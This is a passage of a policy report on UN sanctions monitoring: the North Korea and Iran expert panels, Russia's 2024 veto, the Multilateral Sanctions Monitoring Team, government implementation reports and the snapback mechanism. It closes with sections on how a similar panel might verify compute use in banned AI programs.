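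Many diplomats suspected that some experts on the panel took guidance from their own governments, according to Green and colleagues. Governments also became less willing to give the panel intelligence. Arnold adds that Russia and China used their influence to cut the panel's budget and impose pointless travel restrictions.

### The investigation of the *Chong Chon Gang*

The panel had unusually good access to the *Chong Chon Gang*, the freighter that Panama stopped in July 2013. Panama invited the experts to inspect the cargo the following month. The ship's papers included instructions to load the Cuban weapons first and put the sugar on top.

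In its March 2014 report, the panel rejected Cuba's argument that the weapons were only going for repair. It identified Ocean Maritime Management as the company that had directed the voyage and reported that Chinpo Shipping, a Singapore firm, had paid the ship's canal fees. The sanctions committee designated Ocean Maritime Management four months later.

In early 2015, after months of investigation, the panel reported that 13 of the company's 14 ships had new names and recommended adding the company's other entities to the sanctions list. The committee didn't act on the recommendation, so the ships remained free to trade until the Council froze them in March 2016, about a year later.

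A Singapore court convicted Chinpo in 2016 of breaching the country's North Korea rules and moving money without a license. The High Court overturned the North Korea conviction a year later because prosecutors hadn't shown that the payment could have helped the nuclear program. A panel could therefore be right about a shipment without having enough evidence to convict everyone who helped with it.

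The Security Council took longer to act on other recommendations. In its *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2010), the UN Panel of Experts complained that the eight organizations and five people designated "seriously understate" the number known to be involved. It also suggested that countries demand a cargo declaration before letting planes to and from North Korea cross their airspace. The Council did not require countries to refuse suspicious flights until 2016.

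The reports were useful even when the committee did nothing with them. Arnold writes that governments and companies used the cases in them to improve their own rules, especially in countries that couldn't afford much investigation themselves. Some governments also tried to comply because they didn't want the panel to name them.

### The Russian veto of March 2024

Russia and China voted to renew the panel's mandate in March 2022 and March 2023, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. But by early 2024 Russia was fighting with North Korean weapons, which the sanctions forbid it to buy. *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimated that North Korea had supplied more than 10,000 containers of military equipment and ammunition, possibly including more than 3 million rounds. The panel had begun to report on this trade. It also noted, according to Kenyon's *Russia and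 China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (2026), that Russia had stopped publishing official trade data in April 2022, so outsiders had less to check.

During talks on renewing the panel again, Russia asked the Council to put a one-year limit on the sanctions, which would have let any permanent member end them by vetoing the next extension. The United States refused. The sponsors offered to keep the panel's midterm report confidential as a concession to China, whose companies the panel had embarrassed. They hoped China would persuade Russia to let the panel continue, but Chinese diplomats said they didn't have that much influence.

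On 28 March, thirteen Council members voted to renew the mandate until April 2025, but Russia vetoed the draft. China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel* records the debate. Russia's ambassador called the sanctions "detached from reality" and complained that they had no end date, had not stopped the weapons program and burdened ordinary North Koreans. He accused the panel of publishing biased information and relying on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. China's representative agreed that sanctions shouldn't be indefinite and supported easing them on humanitarian grounds.

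The complaint that sanctions had not stopped North Korea's program was fair, but ending the panel did not address it, because every sanction stayed in force. The charge of bias was weaker, since Russia's own expert had helped approve the reports, but it had some basis. Governments hostile to North Korea supplied many of the panel's leads, so they could influence which cases it pursued even when its evidence was sound.

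The other explanation is that Russia wanted to hide its arms purchases, as the United States, Britain, South Korea and Japan alleged at the meeting. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". This motive probably explains most of the decision, although Russia had also grown more hostile to UN sanctions in general.

In its last weeks the panel sent three experts to Ukraine, who examined the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv on 2 January and identified it as a North Korean Hwasong-11. They wrote that they couldn't independently establish who had fired it, but that Ukrainian data on its path pointed to a launch from Russian territory. Their caution makes the finding more convincing.

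The expert panel on North Korea closed on 30 April 2024. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) explains that the sanctions stayed binding and the sanctions committee kept its powers. But countries lost the panel's technical advice as well as its investigations. In its final report, for example, the panel judged that North Korea probably still needed foreign supplies of some materials for solid-fuel missiles, which gave exporting countries something specific to watch for.

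In mid-May several former experts reportedly gave the committee an unfinished report with evidence that North Korea had laundered $147.5 million through a digital currency platform in March, according to Security Council Report's *August 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). Nobody had a UN mandate to finish the work. The committee can collect evidence itself, but because it decides by consensus, Russia or China can stop it from even inviting a speaker.

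### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

Governments that wanted monitoring to continue considered asking the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to create a new panel. Japan and South Korea doubted that enough countries would support one. In October 2024 they joined Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States in setting up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN.

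Each of the team's reports covers one subject. The first, in May 2025, was on the arms trade with Russia and stated that North Korea had shipped up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024, along with at least 100 ballistic missiles. The second, in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in digital currency in the first nine months of that year. The September 2026 report was on the workers abroad described earlier.

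For the September report, the MSMT used information from its member governments and public sources. It acknowledged that it couldn't independently verify everything it took from the media, but said this material agreed with what its members knew. That agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears, because both accounts could come from the same government. For example, an official might tell a journalist about a work camp that the official's government also reports to the team.

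The team notified 35 countries before publication and gave them a chance to respond. It printed replies that contained "new, substantive information" about the workers or what the country had done about them. This procedure is fair to a government that has investigated and sent workers home, but the report might omit the reply of a government that simply denied the claim.

| | UN panel | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
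| Authority | Security Council resolution | Agreement among 11 governments |
| Members | Eight experts, including a Russian and a Chinese | Participating governments, none of them Russia or China |
| Access to evidence | Shared intelligence, letters, visits by invitation | Members' own intelligence, public sources, contacts with named countries |
| Duty of other states to help | None, but the Council urged them to | None |
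| Who could stop it | Any permanent member, at each renewal | The member governments |
| Recommendations | Sent to a committee that could impose sanctions | Addressed to governments directly |

The eleven governments can give the team intelligence without showing it to Russian or Chinese colleagues, and they don't need those colleagues' approval for a finding. They can also act on the reports themselves. In an October 2026 statement, they and the European Union praised the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over hacking and labor, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). North Korea called the statement part of a conspiracy to justify a hostile policy.

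North Korea would accuse any monitor of partisanship, but the charge has some merit here. All eleven governments are American allies or close partners, and they supply the evidence, judge it and then impose sanctions. Green and colleagues had suggested putting an office in a neutral country and hiring people from states that aren't American allies, but the governments didn't set up the team that way. Arnold predicted that many countries would see Western monitoring as intelligence propaganda, however good its evidence.

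A monitor that takes sides can still be accurate. By the end of April 2025, a month before the team's first report appeared, Russia and North Korea had both confirmed that North Korean troops fought for Russia. But an official in a country friendly to both sides could cite the UN panel without seeming to favor one, which is hard to do when citing the team.

### The Iran panel that never started work

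Resolution 1929 created a separate panel for Iran in 2010, and the 2015 nuclear deal ended it. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the old sanctions in September 2025, and governments that accept the procedure hold that this also restored the panel. The UN Secretariat restored the committee's website and sanctions list. The panel's mandate ran until 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

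The revived panel on Iran sanctions never had any members. The Secretariat proposed eight candidates in April 2026, and China and Russia rejected them all, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). Council members had to agree on the appointments by consensus (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Russia's ambassador had already told the Council in March that he saw no reason to restart the sanctions committee.

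On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed extending the Iran panel for one year. Eleven members voted for the extension, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The vetoes removed the panel's legal basis but made little difference to monitoring, because there had been none for a year. Rejecting candidates for the panel had already prevented it from working, and drew far less attention than the public veto Russia had to cast and explain to end the North Korean panel. According to Arnold, Russia had also held up experts for four African sanctions panels in 2021.

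The General Assembly has met after every veto since 2022 to discuss it. At the meeting on 1 October, the British ambassador insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member, as Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reports. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said Washington would form its own panel and invite other countries to join. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that he didn't explain how the panel would work but named cases for it. He said Iran had exported arms to Russia, Venezuela and African countries, and that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armored vehicles in late 2025.

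France also promised to study how to enforce the sanctions, and a team modeled on the MSMT is one option. It would be seen as less neutral than the MSMT from the start, since the United States has been at war with Iran for much of 2026. A panel that included several countries outside the conflict might do better, but those countries would have to accept friction with Russia and China for joining.

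The IAEA can't replace a sanctions panel, because its inspectors account for nuclear material inside Iran, whereas a panel looks for purchases, payments and shipments abroad. The IAEA's nuclear work has also shrunk. In November 2026 its director said the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026).

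### What a panel on AI could see

Experts investigating a banned AI program would know much more about its hardware than about how the program used it. They could begin with chip sales, because manufacturers' records show which serial numbers went to which buyers. If a company had bought 40,000 chips and investigators could find only 31,000 in its data centers, the company would have to account for the other 9,000. If it had resold them through brokers, the panel would have to follow invoices from country to country, as the North Korea panel followed ships.

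Large data centers are also visible from above. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates their power from satellite images and construction permits, partly by looking at the cooling equipment. At about 1.35 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other overheads, a 50-megawatt site could run

50,000 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 37,000 chips.

If the power estimate were wrong by 20 percent, the true number could be between about 30,000 and 44,000. That range is narrow enough to tell whether a site could complete a training run of about 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The photograph can't show whether anyone did so, because the same building could be used to run a model that answers customers' questions.

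Electricity records might help a little in identifying training runs. The power used to serve customers often rises and falls with the time of day, while a training run tends to draw power steadily for weeks. But an operator can fill quiet hours with other work, so a steady load isn't proof of training. Photographs and power bills wouldn't be much use for detecting the 370 chips needed for a 10^24 run, which together draw about as much power as an ordinary commercial building.

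For programs of that size, cloud records would be better evidence. The provider's bills would show who paid for the run's 800,000 chip-hours. A customer could hide the run by splitting it among twenty accounts, each using 40,000 chip-hours, or about 19 chips running nonstop for 90 days. The provider might still notice that the accounts shared a payment source or exchanged data. But the panel would need the provider's cooperation, and a government protecting the program could forbid the provider to hand over its records.

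None of these records would show what a model was meant to do, so the panel would probably need to hear from someone who had worked on it. In resolution 1874, the Council asked "other interested parties" as well as states for help, so an engineer could have written to the North Korea panel. An AI engineer who did the same might face a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or prison in some countries, and a UN panel has no police to protect witnesses.

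The panel could check an engineer's account against records of power use and chip sales. If she said that a training run had used 30,000 chips from March to May, the site should have drawn about 40 megawatts during those months, and sales records should show that the company had enough chips. Agreement among the three would be good evidence that the run took place, but it wouldn't show that the resulting model was dangerous. Experts would have to test the model to find that out, and they couldn't do so if the laboratory kept it private.

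Other activities would leave almost no evidence, such as copying a stolen model onto a few disks, slightly retraining a published model, or discovering a method that needs half as much computing. The panel might also report too late, since a 90-day training run could start and finish between two of its half-yearly reports.

### Who would trust it

AI companies would worry that a panel might leak their secrets. A leaked North Korea report might expose a shipping agent, while a leaked AI report could give competitors the design of a data center or the details of a training method. The suspicion that experts answered to their governments would be worse on an AI panel, because American and Chinese companies compete in the same business, and neither country's laboratories would want an expert from the other reading their records. The panel could reduce the risk by collecting only chip counts,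 power use and dates, but then it would learn less about the models.

Both governments might accept a panel that investigated a third country's program. If it began investigating their own companies, or a partner's, either could reject its experts, as Russia and China did with the Iran panel. The General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but that panel summarizes research and has no mandate to investigate companies or governments.

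A group of willing governments could also copy the MSMT. If the United States led the group, countries that bought Chinese chips or models could suspect it of a commercial motive, which nobody could reasonably suspect in an investigation of North Korean coal. The group's most persuasive evidence would probably be evidence that outsiders can check themselves. A research group in Brazil or India can't check an intelligence report, but it can buy its own satellite image of a data center and count the cooling units.

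## What governments report about enforcement

The Security Council also asks each government to send the sanctions committee an implementation report, usually a letter describing the laws, licensing rules and inspections the government uses to apply a resolution. A veto can't stop these reports, because each government writes its own. But nearly a third of UN members have never sent one about North Korea, and many of the others promised to comply without explaining how.

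### Deadlines without penalties

Resolution 1718 gave states 30 days to report, and resolution 1874 gave them 45. Later resolutions on North Korea allowed 90 days, and the four on Iran allowed 60. Resolution 2397 also required separate reports on North Korean workers, one after 15 months and another after 27.

On North Korea, the Council at first only called upon states to report, but in its last three resolutions, starting in August 2017, it required them to. On Iran, it required reports in resolution 1737 but only requested them in the next three resolutions.

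The North Korea committee offers governments an optional checklist. *The Value of Reporting* (Atwood, Giezendanner and Timmermans, 2023), a study for the Small Arms Survey, explains that the committee uses it to ask whether a government has adopted laws or procedures for each measure and what they are "in detail".

A government that doesn't report faces no penalty. In the UN Security Council's *Chair’s statement* (2024), the committee's chair told governments that many reports were still missing, reminded them of their obligation and offered to help. The committee tells the Council how many reports have arrived but doesn't grade them. The Iran panel assessed reports every three months, but this carried no penalty either.

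### How many governments reported

The Iran committee's chairs regularly gave the Council an updated count of government reports. The figures below come from two UN News articles, *Scores of countries reporting on Iran sanctions, Security Council told* (2007) and *Head of Iran sanctions monitoring group reports to Security Council* (2008), Scoop's *UNSC*, and the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1737 (2006)* (2012).

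| Resolution | September 2007 | June 2008 | March 2010 | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1737 (December 2006) | 81 | 89 | 91 | 96 |
| 1747 (March 2007) | 67 | 76 | 78 | 83 |
| 1803 (March 2008) | | 51 | 67 | 77 |
| 1929 (June 2010) | | | | 77 |

Five years after the first deadline, about half of the UN's members had reported on resolution 1737. Colombia, which chaired the committee in 2011, sent its first report that year, covering all four resolutions.

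Governments submitted fewer reports on the later resolutions, but they had also had less time to report on the newer ones. About eighteen months after adoption, resolution 1737 had 89 reports and resolution 1929 had 77. Resolution 1803 had only 67 after two years. Reporting therefore dropped after the first resolution but partly recovered in 2010 and 2011, when the new panel was visiting governments and assessing their reports.

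For North Korea, the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018) gives the totals at the end of 2018:

| Resolution | Age at the end of 2018 | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2270 | 34 months | 111 |
| 2321 | 25 months | 102 |
| 2371 | 17 months | 84 |
| 2375 | 15 months | 83 |
| 2397 | 12 months | 66 |

Many reports on resolution 2270 came late. An early count in NK News' *Forty-two UN states file N. Korea sanctions reports so far* found fewer than half of the reports eventually filed. The binding wording of the last three resolutions doesn't seem to have brought in more reports, although the shorter time for reporting on them makes the comparison uncertain.

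Atwood and colleagues counted 670 reports on North Korea sanctions up to October 2022, from 130 of the 192 other UN members. About 68 percent arrived after 2016. Only 63 countries had reported on resolution 2094 of 2013, and 46 had reported on all eight resolutions that called for reports.

| Region | Countries | Never reported | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 30 | 8 percent |
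| Americas | 35 | 15 | 13 percent |
| Asia | 46 | 7 | 31 percent |
| Europe | 43 | 0 | 44 percent |
| Oceania | 14 | 10 | 3 percent |

The 27 members of the European Union sent 29 percent of all the reports, but their reports add less than that share suggests. These countries apply most of the sanctions through the same EU regulations, so their reports can describe much the same law.

### What the reports contain

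Iraq's report is typical of those that give little detail. In the *Note verbale dated 12 February 2018 from the Permanent Mission of Iraq*, Iraq told the committee that it had instructed "the relevant Iraqi agencies to comply" with four resolutions, and promised details later. A reader can't tell which agencies these were, what law they would use, or whether Iraq had any trade with North Korea to stop.

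Atwood and colleagues found similar phrases in many reports. Some governments listed the disarmament treaties they had joined instead of the laws they used to enforce the sanctions. Others listed laws without explaining how they applied to the resolution. The study mainly counted reports and didn't examine each one closely, so it can't show what share were this weak.

A few numbers can make a report much more informative, as two reports on North Korean workers show. Russia and China each had to report to the committee in March 2019 on the workers they had sent home during the previous year. Reuters saw both reports and said each was a page long.

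| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 30,023 with valid permits | No figure |
| Workers at the end | 11,490 with valid permits | No figure |
| Share sent home | About 62 percent, from these figures | "More than half" |

China's wording was just enough to meet the resolution, which required an explanation only from countries that had sent home fewer than half of their workers. Nobody could check the claim without knowing how many workers China had at the start.

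Russia's report was much stronger because investigators could compare its figures with visa records or a later count. But the report counted work permits, so it would have missed anyone working on a student visa, as many North Koreans in Russia now do. The figures may have been accurate in 2019, but they became outdated once Russia let more workers in.

A government can also report its laws correctly but leave out what its customs officers found. Information about seizures often reached the Iran committee separately. According to the UN Security Council, the committee received six notices of suspected violations in 2011. Five described shipments that a government had inspected and seized, three containing conventional arms and two containing dual-use goods. The panel then inspected the evidence in five of the six cases. The notices gave investigators much more to work with than a general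 promise to comply.

### Why governments don't report

Lack of staff is the most obvious explanation. Atwood and colleagues found that 17 of 27 low-income countries had never reported on North Korea, compared with 7 of 59 high-income ones, all seven of them small island states. On average, low-income countries had reported on 2.1 of the eight resolutions. If the average covers only the ten that had ever reported, it rises to

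2.1 × 27 ÷ 10 ≈ 5.7 resolutions.

The same calculation for high-income countries gives about 6.8. Submitting the first report therefore seems to be the main obstacle for poor countries, perhaps because somebody has to find the relevant laws and get several ministries to agree on a text.

The study also compared reporting with a country's score on the Fragile States Index, which rates the risk that a state will break down. Of the 50 least fragile countries, 48 had reported, but only 22 of the 49 most fragile had. Atwood and colleagues think fragility may matter more than income. It is hard to tell from their figures, since the 25 least fragile countries all have high incomes and most of the 25 most fragile have low ones. There are also exceptions, such as Sudan and Eritrea, which reported on all eight resolutions, and Iceland, which reported on two.

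Reporting on other subjects gives good reason to doubt that staff shortages explain most of the gap. Only 24 of Africa's 54 countries have sent a report on North Korea, but 53 have sent at least one under the UN's Programme of Action on small arms, which isn't legally binding. Eighteen of the 53 sent no more than three reports in about twenty years, so writing them may still be a burden. But nearly all of Africa's governments could produce a report on a subject that mattered to them. According to the UN, 185 countries have also reported under resolution 1540, a general rule on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups.

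Many governments probably saw little reason to report on North Korea. Some told the committee that they had no contact with the country. Its seven nearest neighbors had each reported on all eight resolutions, while the next thirteen had reported on an average of about four. Countries with very large ports also reported more than others in their region. In Africa, countries with such ports reported on an average of 5.7 resolutions, compared with 2.3 for the continent as a whole.

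Low trade with North Korea doesn't explain all the missing reports. Mallory's 2021 study for the RAND Corporation, which Atwood and colleagues cite, found 150 organizations linked to North Korea in 38 African countries. Several African governments had bought North Korean weapons since the liberation wars of the 1960s to 1980s. A government may not report because it considers an old supplier unimportant to its own security, or because it prefers not to describe the relationship.

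Repeated deadlines may also have tired officials. The five resolutions of 2016 and 2017 that asked for reports came within 22 months, and states also had to report on other sanctions and arms agreements. Of the 670 reports, 154 covered more than one resolution. But if fatigue were the main cause, reporting should have fallen steadily, and resolution 2094 drew far fewer reports than resolution 2270 did three years later, when the Council was tightening the sanctions quickly and the United States was pressing other countries to enforce them.

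A lack of sanctions laws doesn't fully explain why governments fail to report, because some that have such laws report late or not at all. Namibia passed a law covering sanctions in 2014 but didn't send its first report until 2017. Zambia passed one in 2018 and had never reported at the time of the study.

China and Russia reported on every resolution, so a wish to protect North Korea doesn't explain the missing reports either. China's reports were often detailed, but Mallory found far more evasion in China than in any other Asian country. A government that wants to protect North Korea can report on its laws on time and still enforce them selectively.

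Lack of interest, made worse by small staffs, therefore seems to explain most failures to report. A committee may get more reports by making the work easier. In 2018 the North Korea committee updated its reporting guidelines and held five regional meetings for governments. Atwood and colleagues suggest that it also send reminders and let governments update an earlier report instead of starting again. Nobody seems to have tested how much such help raises the number of reports, and it would not make a protective government's report more truthful.

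### Whose reports would matter for AI

Only a few governments could report on the production of advanced chips and the machines that make them, mainly those of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Taiwan would have difficulty reporting because it isn't a UN member. It cut off trade with North Korea in 2017 anyway, but the committee's table lists only member states, and China would object to a separate Taiwanese report. The United States could fill part of the gap by reporting sales by Nvidia and AMD, which design their chips in America and have them made in Taiwan.

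Chips are harder to track after the first sale, so the most useful reports would come from countries such as Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, where brokers resell them or data centers rent them out.

Some of these countries reported on only some of the earlier sanctions resolutions. The Emirates had reported on five of the eight North Korea resolutions by 2022, and Indonesia on two of the four Iran resolutions by the end of 2011. Brazil, another country covered by the new American license rule, had reported on all twelve. All of these governments can afford to write reports, so an AI committee would mostly need to worry about what they left out of them.

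Copies of national laws would be of little use for finding missing chips. Each government would need to report how many chips it imported, how many it exported again, and how many its inspectors found in data centers. Suppose a country reported

100,000 imported − 20,000 exported − 79,000 found = 1,000 missing.

The missing chips are only 1 percent of imports, about what careless bookkeeping could produce. If they were H100s, they would still be enough for two simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^24 FLOP each. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need 37,000 H100s, and even a rough national count should reveal that many missing.

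The committee could compare these reports with those from the selling countries. If exporters reported sending 100,000 chips to Malaysia and Malaysia reported receiving 90,000, investigators could look into the difference of 10,000. If Malaysia sent no report, they would still have the exporters' figures. The method would work less well for chips sold by a country that supported the banned program, since neither the buyer nor the seller would want to report the sale.

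Counting chips also wouldn't reveal who was renting them. Governments would have to report data centers' large customers too, and they would need a disclosure law like the one Malaysia is drafting to do so. Until that law passes, Malaysia could accurately report what its customs officers had recorded and still miss a foreign customer renting the chips.

Host countries want to keep buying chips for their data centers, which gives them a reason to answer that most governments lacked in the North Korean case. A country that never traded with North Korea lost nothing by ignoring the committee's letters. An exporting government, however, could refuse new chip licenses until the host country had accounted for earlier shipments.

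## Expiry dates and the automatic return of sanctions

Missing reports weaken sanctions but don't end them. How long a measure lasts depends on what happens if the Security Council does nothing, because any permanent member can usually block action.

The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so they continue until the Council adopts a resolution lifting them, and the United States could veto that resolution. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) recounts that the legal scholar David Caron called this power to keep a measure in force the "reverse veto". The United States used it after the 1991 Gulf War to stop the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq.

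A panel's mandate has a sunset clause: it lapses on a fixed date unless the Council renews it, so one veto can end it. Resolution 2231, the Council's 2015 resolution on Iran, put sunset clauses on sanctions too. It also contained snapback, a procedure that restores lifted sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

| Measure | If the Council does nothing | What one permanent member can block | Who gains from a deadlock |
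|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on North Korea | They continue | Lifting or easing them | Supporters of the sanctions |
| Panel of experts | Its mandate ends | Renewing it | Opponents of monitoring |
| Arms and missile restrictions in resolution 2231 | They lapse on a set date | Extending them | Iran and its trading partners |
| Lifted Iran sanctions, after a snapback notice | They return after 30 days | Keeping them lifted | Supporters of the sanctions |

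### The dates in resolution 2231

Iran reached the 2015 nuclear deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The Council endorsed it six days later in resolution 2231, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The old sanctions ended on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had cut back its program. A shorter set of restrictions took their place, with end dates counted from 18 October 2015:

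- After five years, states would no longer need the Council's approval to sell Iran heavy weapons or to buy Iranian arms.
- After eight years, the restrictions on missile technology would end, along with the remaining asset freezes.
- After ten years, everything else would end, including the procurement channel and snapback itself, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda.

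Iran had wanted all the sanctions to end at once. It accepted the new measures, according to *Security Council establishes a mechanism for tasks related to the Iran JCPOA* (Sievers and Daws, 2016), but the negotiators took care to make them look different from sanctions. The negotiators called the measures "restrictions", and the Council appointed one of its members as a "facilitator" instead of setting up a committee. Russia and China also wanted the arms embargo to end immediately, while the United States wanted to keep it, so they compromised on keeping it for five years.

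Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, attacked the expiry dates before negotiators had finished the deal. He told the US Congress in March 2015 that a decade was "the blink of an eye in the life of a nation". He warned that Iran could obey the deal, wait for the limits to expire, and then enrich uranium on an industrial scale without facing sanctions. President Trump made much the same objection when he left the deal in 2018.

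Defenders of the deal answered that Iran's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons would never expire. The Congressional Research Service notes that Iran would have remained bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection agreements after most of the deal's limits ended. The caps on Iran's enrichment level and uranium stock were also to last fifteen years, longer than the UN restrictions. But snapback was available for only ten years, so the Council would have had no automatic penalty for breaches in the last five years of the caps.

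The expiry dates were probably necessary to get a deal. It is impossible to know whether Iran would have kept to the limits until they expired, because the United States left the deal after less than three years.

### How snapback reverses the vote

Under paragraphs 11 and 12 of resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. If the Council didn't adopt a resolution, the old sanctions returned.

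Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary proposal to restore sanctions. Under snapback, the Security Council would instead vote on a proposal to continue sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France could veto it and bring the sanctions back. President Obama told Americans in August 2015 that "America can trigger snapback on our own", as Galbraith notes.

Galbraith calls this kind of clause a trigger termination, because it lets someone other than the Council end part of a resolution. Each one specifies who can activate it, what standard they must apply and how long the change takes. In 1999, for example, the Council decided that some sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. Resolution 2231 set a much looser condition, since one government's belief was enough to activate the clause. Galbraith considers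 the clause lawful, "though with little room to spare", and recommends stricter conditions for most future triggers. No Council member questioned its legality at the time.

The state that filed the complaint could withdraw it within the 30 days, which gave both sides a last chance to bargain. If the sanctions returned, the resolution protected existing contracts only if they were consistent with both the deal and the old resolutions, so a contract for banned centrifuge parts would not be protected.

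### The failed attempt of 2020

On 14 August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend the arms embargo on Iran indefinitely. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it. China and Russia voted against, and the other eleven members abstained, including Britain, France and Germany. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto.

Six days later the United States started snapback, although it had left the deal two years earlier. The legal case it sent to the UN, *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (Craft, 2020), relied on a paragraph of resolution 2231 that lists the United States among the deal's participants, a list the Council had never changed. The remaining parties replied that a country that had quit the deal could not be a participant.

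According to the Congressional Research Service, the Council's president sided with the governments that rejected the American claim. When the United States declared the sanctions restored in September 2020, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that he could not act because it was uncertain whether they had been. The arms restrictions ended on schedule on 18 October, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. No veto could stop snapback, but it had little effect because the UN Secretariat and nearly all other governments refused to recognize it.

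### What Europe kept in 2023

The missile restrictions ended on 18 October 2023. Iran had been supplying Russia with attack drones since 2022, and Western governments argued that the restrictions covered these drones. Once the restrictions ended, a buyer no longer needed the Security Council's permission.

Britain and the European Union had promised to lift many of their own nuclear and missile sanctions on the same day, but they kept them, citing Iran's breaches of the deal. National laws can stay in force after UN sanctions expire, but they bind fewer people. European companies still couldn't sell Iran missile parts, but Russian companies could now do so without breaking any UN rule. Russia used the decision to keep the sanctions as an argument two years later.

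### The return in 2025

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council that Iran was not keeping its commitments, which started the 30-day snapback procedure. They had offered to delay snapback if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The sunset clause was meant to close the dispute, but it pushed the Europeans to act because the snapback option would expire on 18 October, and a notice after mid-September would have come too late.

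South Korea, the Council's president that month, submitted the required resolution. According to the United Nations, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to continue sanctions relief. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The Western members didn't need their vetoes because the resolution received only four votes in favour.

China and Russia then proposed extending the deal and resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026, "with a possibility for a further extension", according to the text at the Jewish Virtual Library. The proposal failed on 26 September, again with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025).

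The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. That was 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, which is why many accounts give the 27th, while the British delegation gives the 28th. Six of the seven terminated resolutions came back, and the other, resolution 2224, had only extended the expert panel's mandate.

### Was the return valid?

Russia had prepared its case before the Europeans acted. Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, argued that the Council had made the whole deal binding by endorsing it and attaching it to resolution 2231. The American withdrawal and Europe's failure to deliver the promised economic benefits would then be breaches of a Council resolution. The resolution's wording only weakly supports this, because the Council "endorses" the deal and "urges" its implementation, but "decides" that the old sanctions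 will return if it doesn't vote to keep them lifted.

Polyanskiy also argued that a state can't claim rights under an agreement while breaking it. He accused the Europeans of complying with American sanctions, keeping their own in 2023 and adding more in October 2024. France told the Council in March 2026 that it had never violated the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. But resolution 2231 let any participant state give notice, even one that had violated the deal. Iran's Mission to the UN compares the European notice to the failed American one, but the United States had announced that it was leaving the deal, while the three European countries had stayed in it.

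Russia's procedural objection is better. Under the deal, a complaint had to go first to a commission of the deal's members, then to their foreign ministers or a three-person advisory board. The Europeans say they started this process in January 2020. Polyanskiy answered that the commission never agreed to start it, and that the rules left gaps only consensus could fill, such as whether to count calendar days or working days.

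Galbraith, writing ten years before the dispute, also understood the deal to require this step before a notice to the Council. But she said it would last at most 35 days unless the members extended it by consensus. If all the members had to agree before the step could begin, Iran could have blocked every complaint against itself, which can't have been the purpose. The resolution also only "encourages" the members to use the procedure. The Europeans would have had a stronger case if they had started it again in 2025, but their notice probably isn't void because they didn't.

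Russia, China and Iran also blame the United States for the collapse of the deal. They argue that Iran lawfully exceeded the limits in response to the American withdrawal, since the deal let a member with an unresolved complaint stop performing "in whole or in part". They have a good point about who broke the deal first. But snapback depended on whether the notifying state believed there was significant non-performance, and Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent gave the Europeans ample reason to believe it. According to the IAEA, Iran had stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021 (DiCarlo, 2025, *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*).

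China and Iran also object that the Council never reached a consensus on the notice, but none was needed, because snapback takes effect when the Council fails to agree on relief. Finally, they argue that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Under paragraph 9, however, the resolution doesn't expire if the old sanctions have already returned, so this argument holds only if one of their others does.

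The European reading fits the text better overall, but no court can impose an answer. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which Russia and China could disregard.

### Sanctions that only some governments recognize

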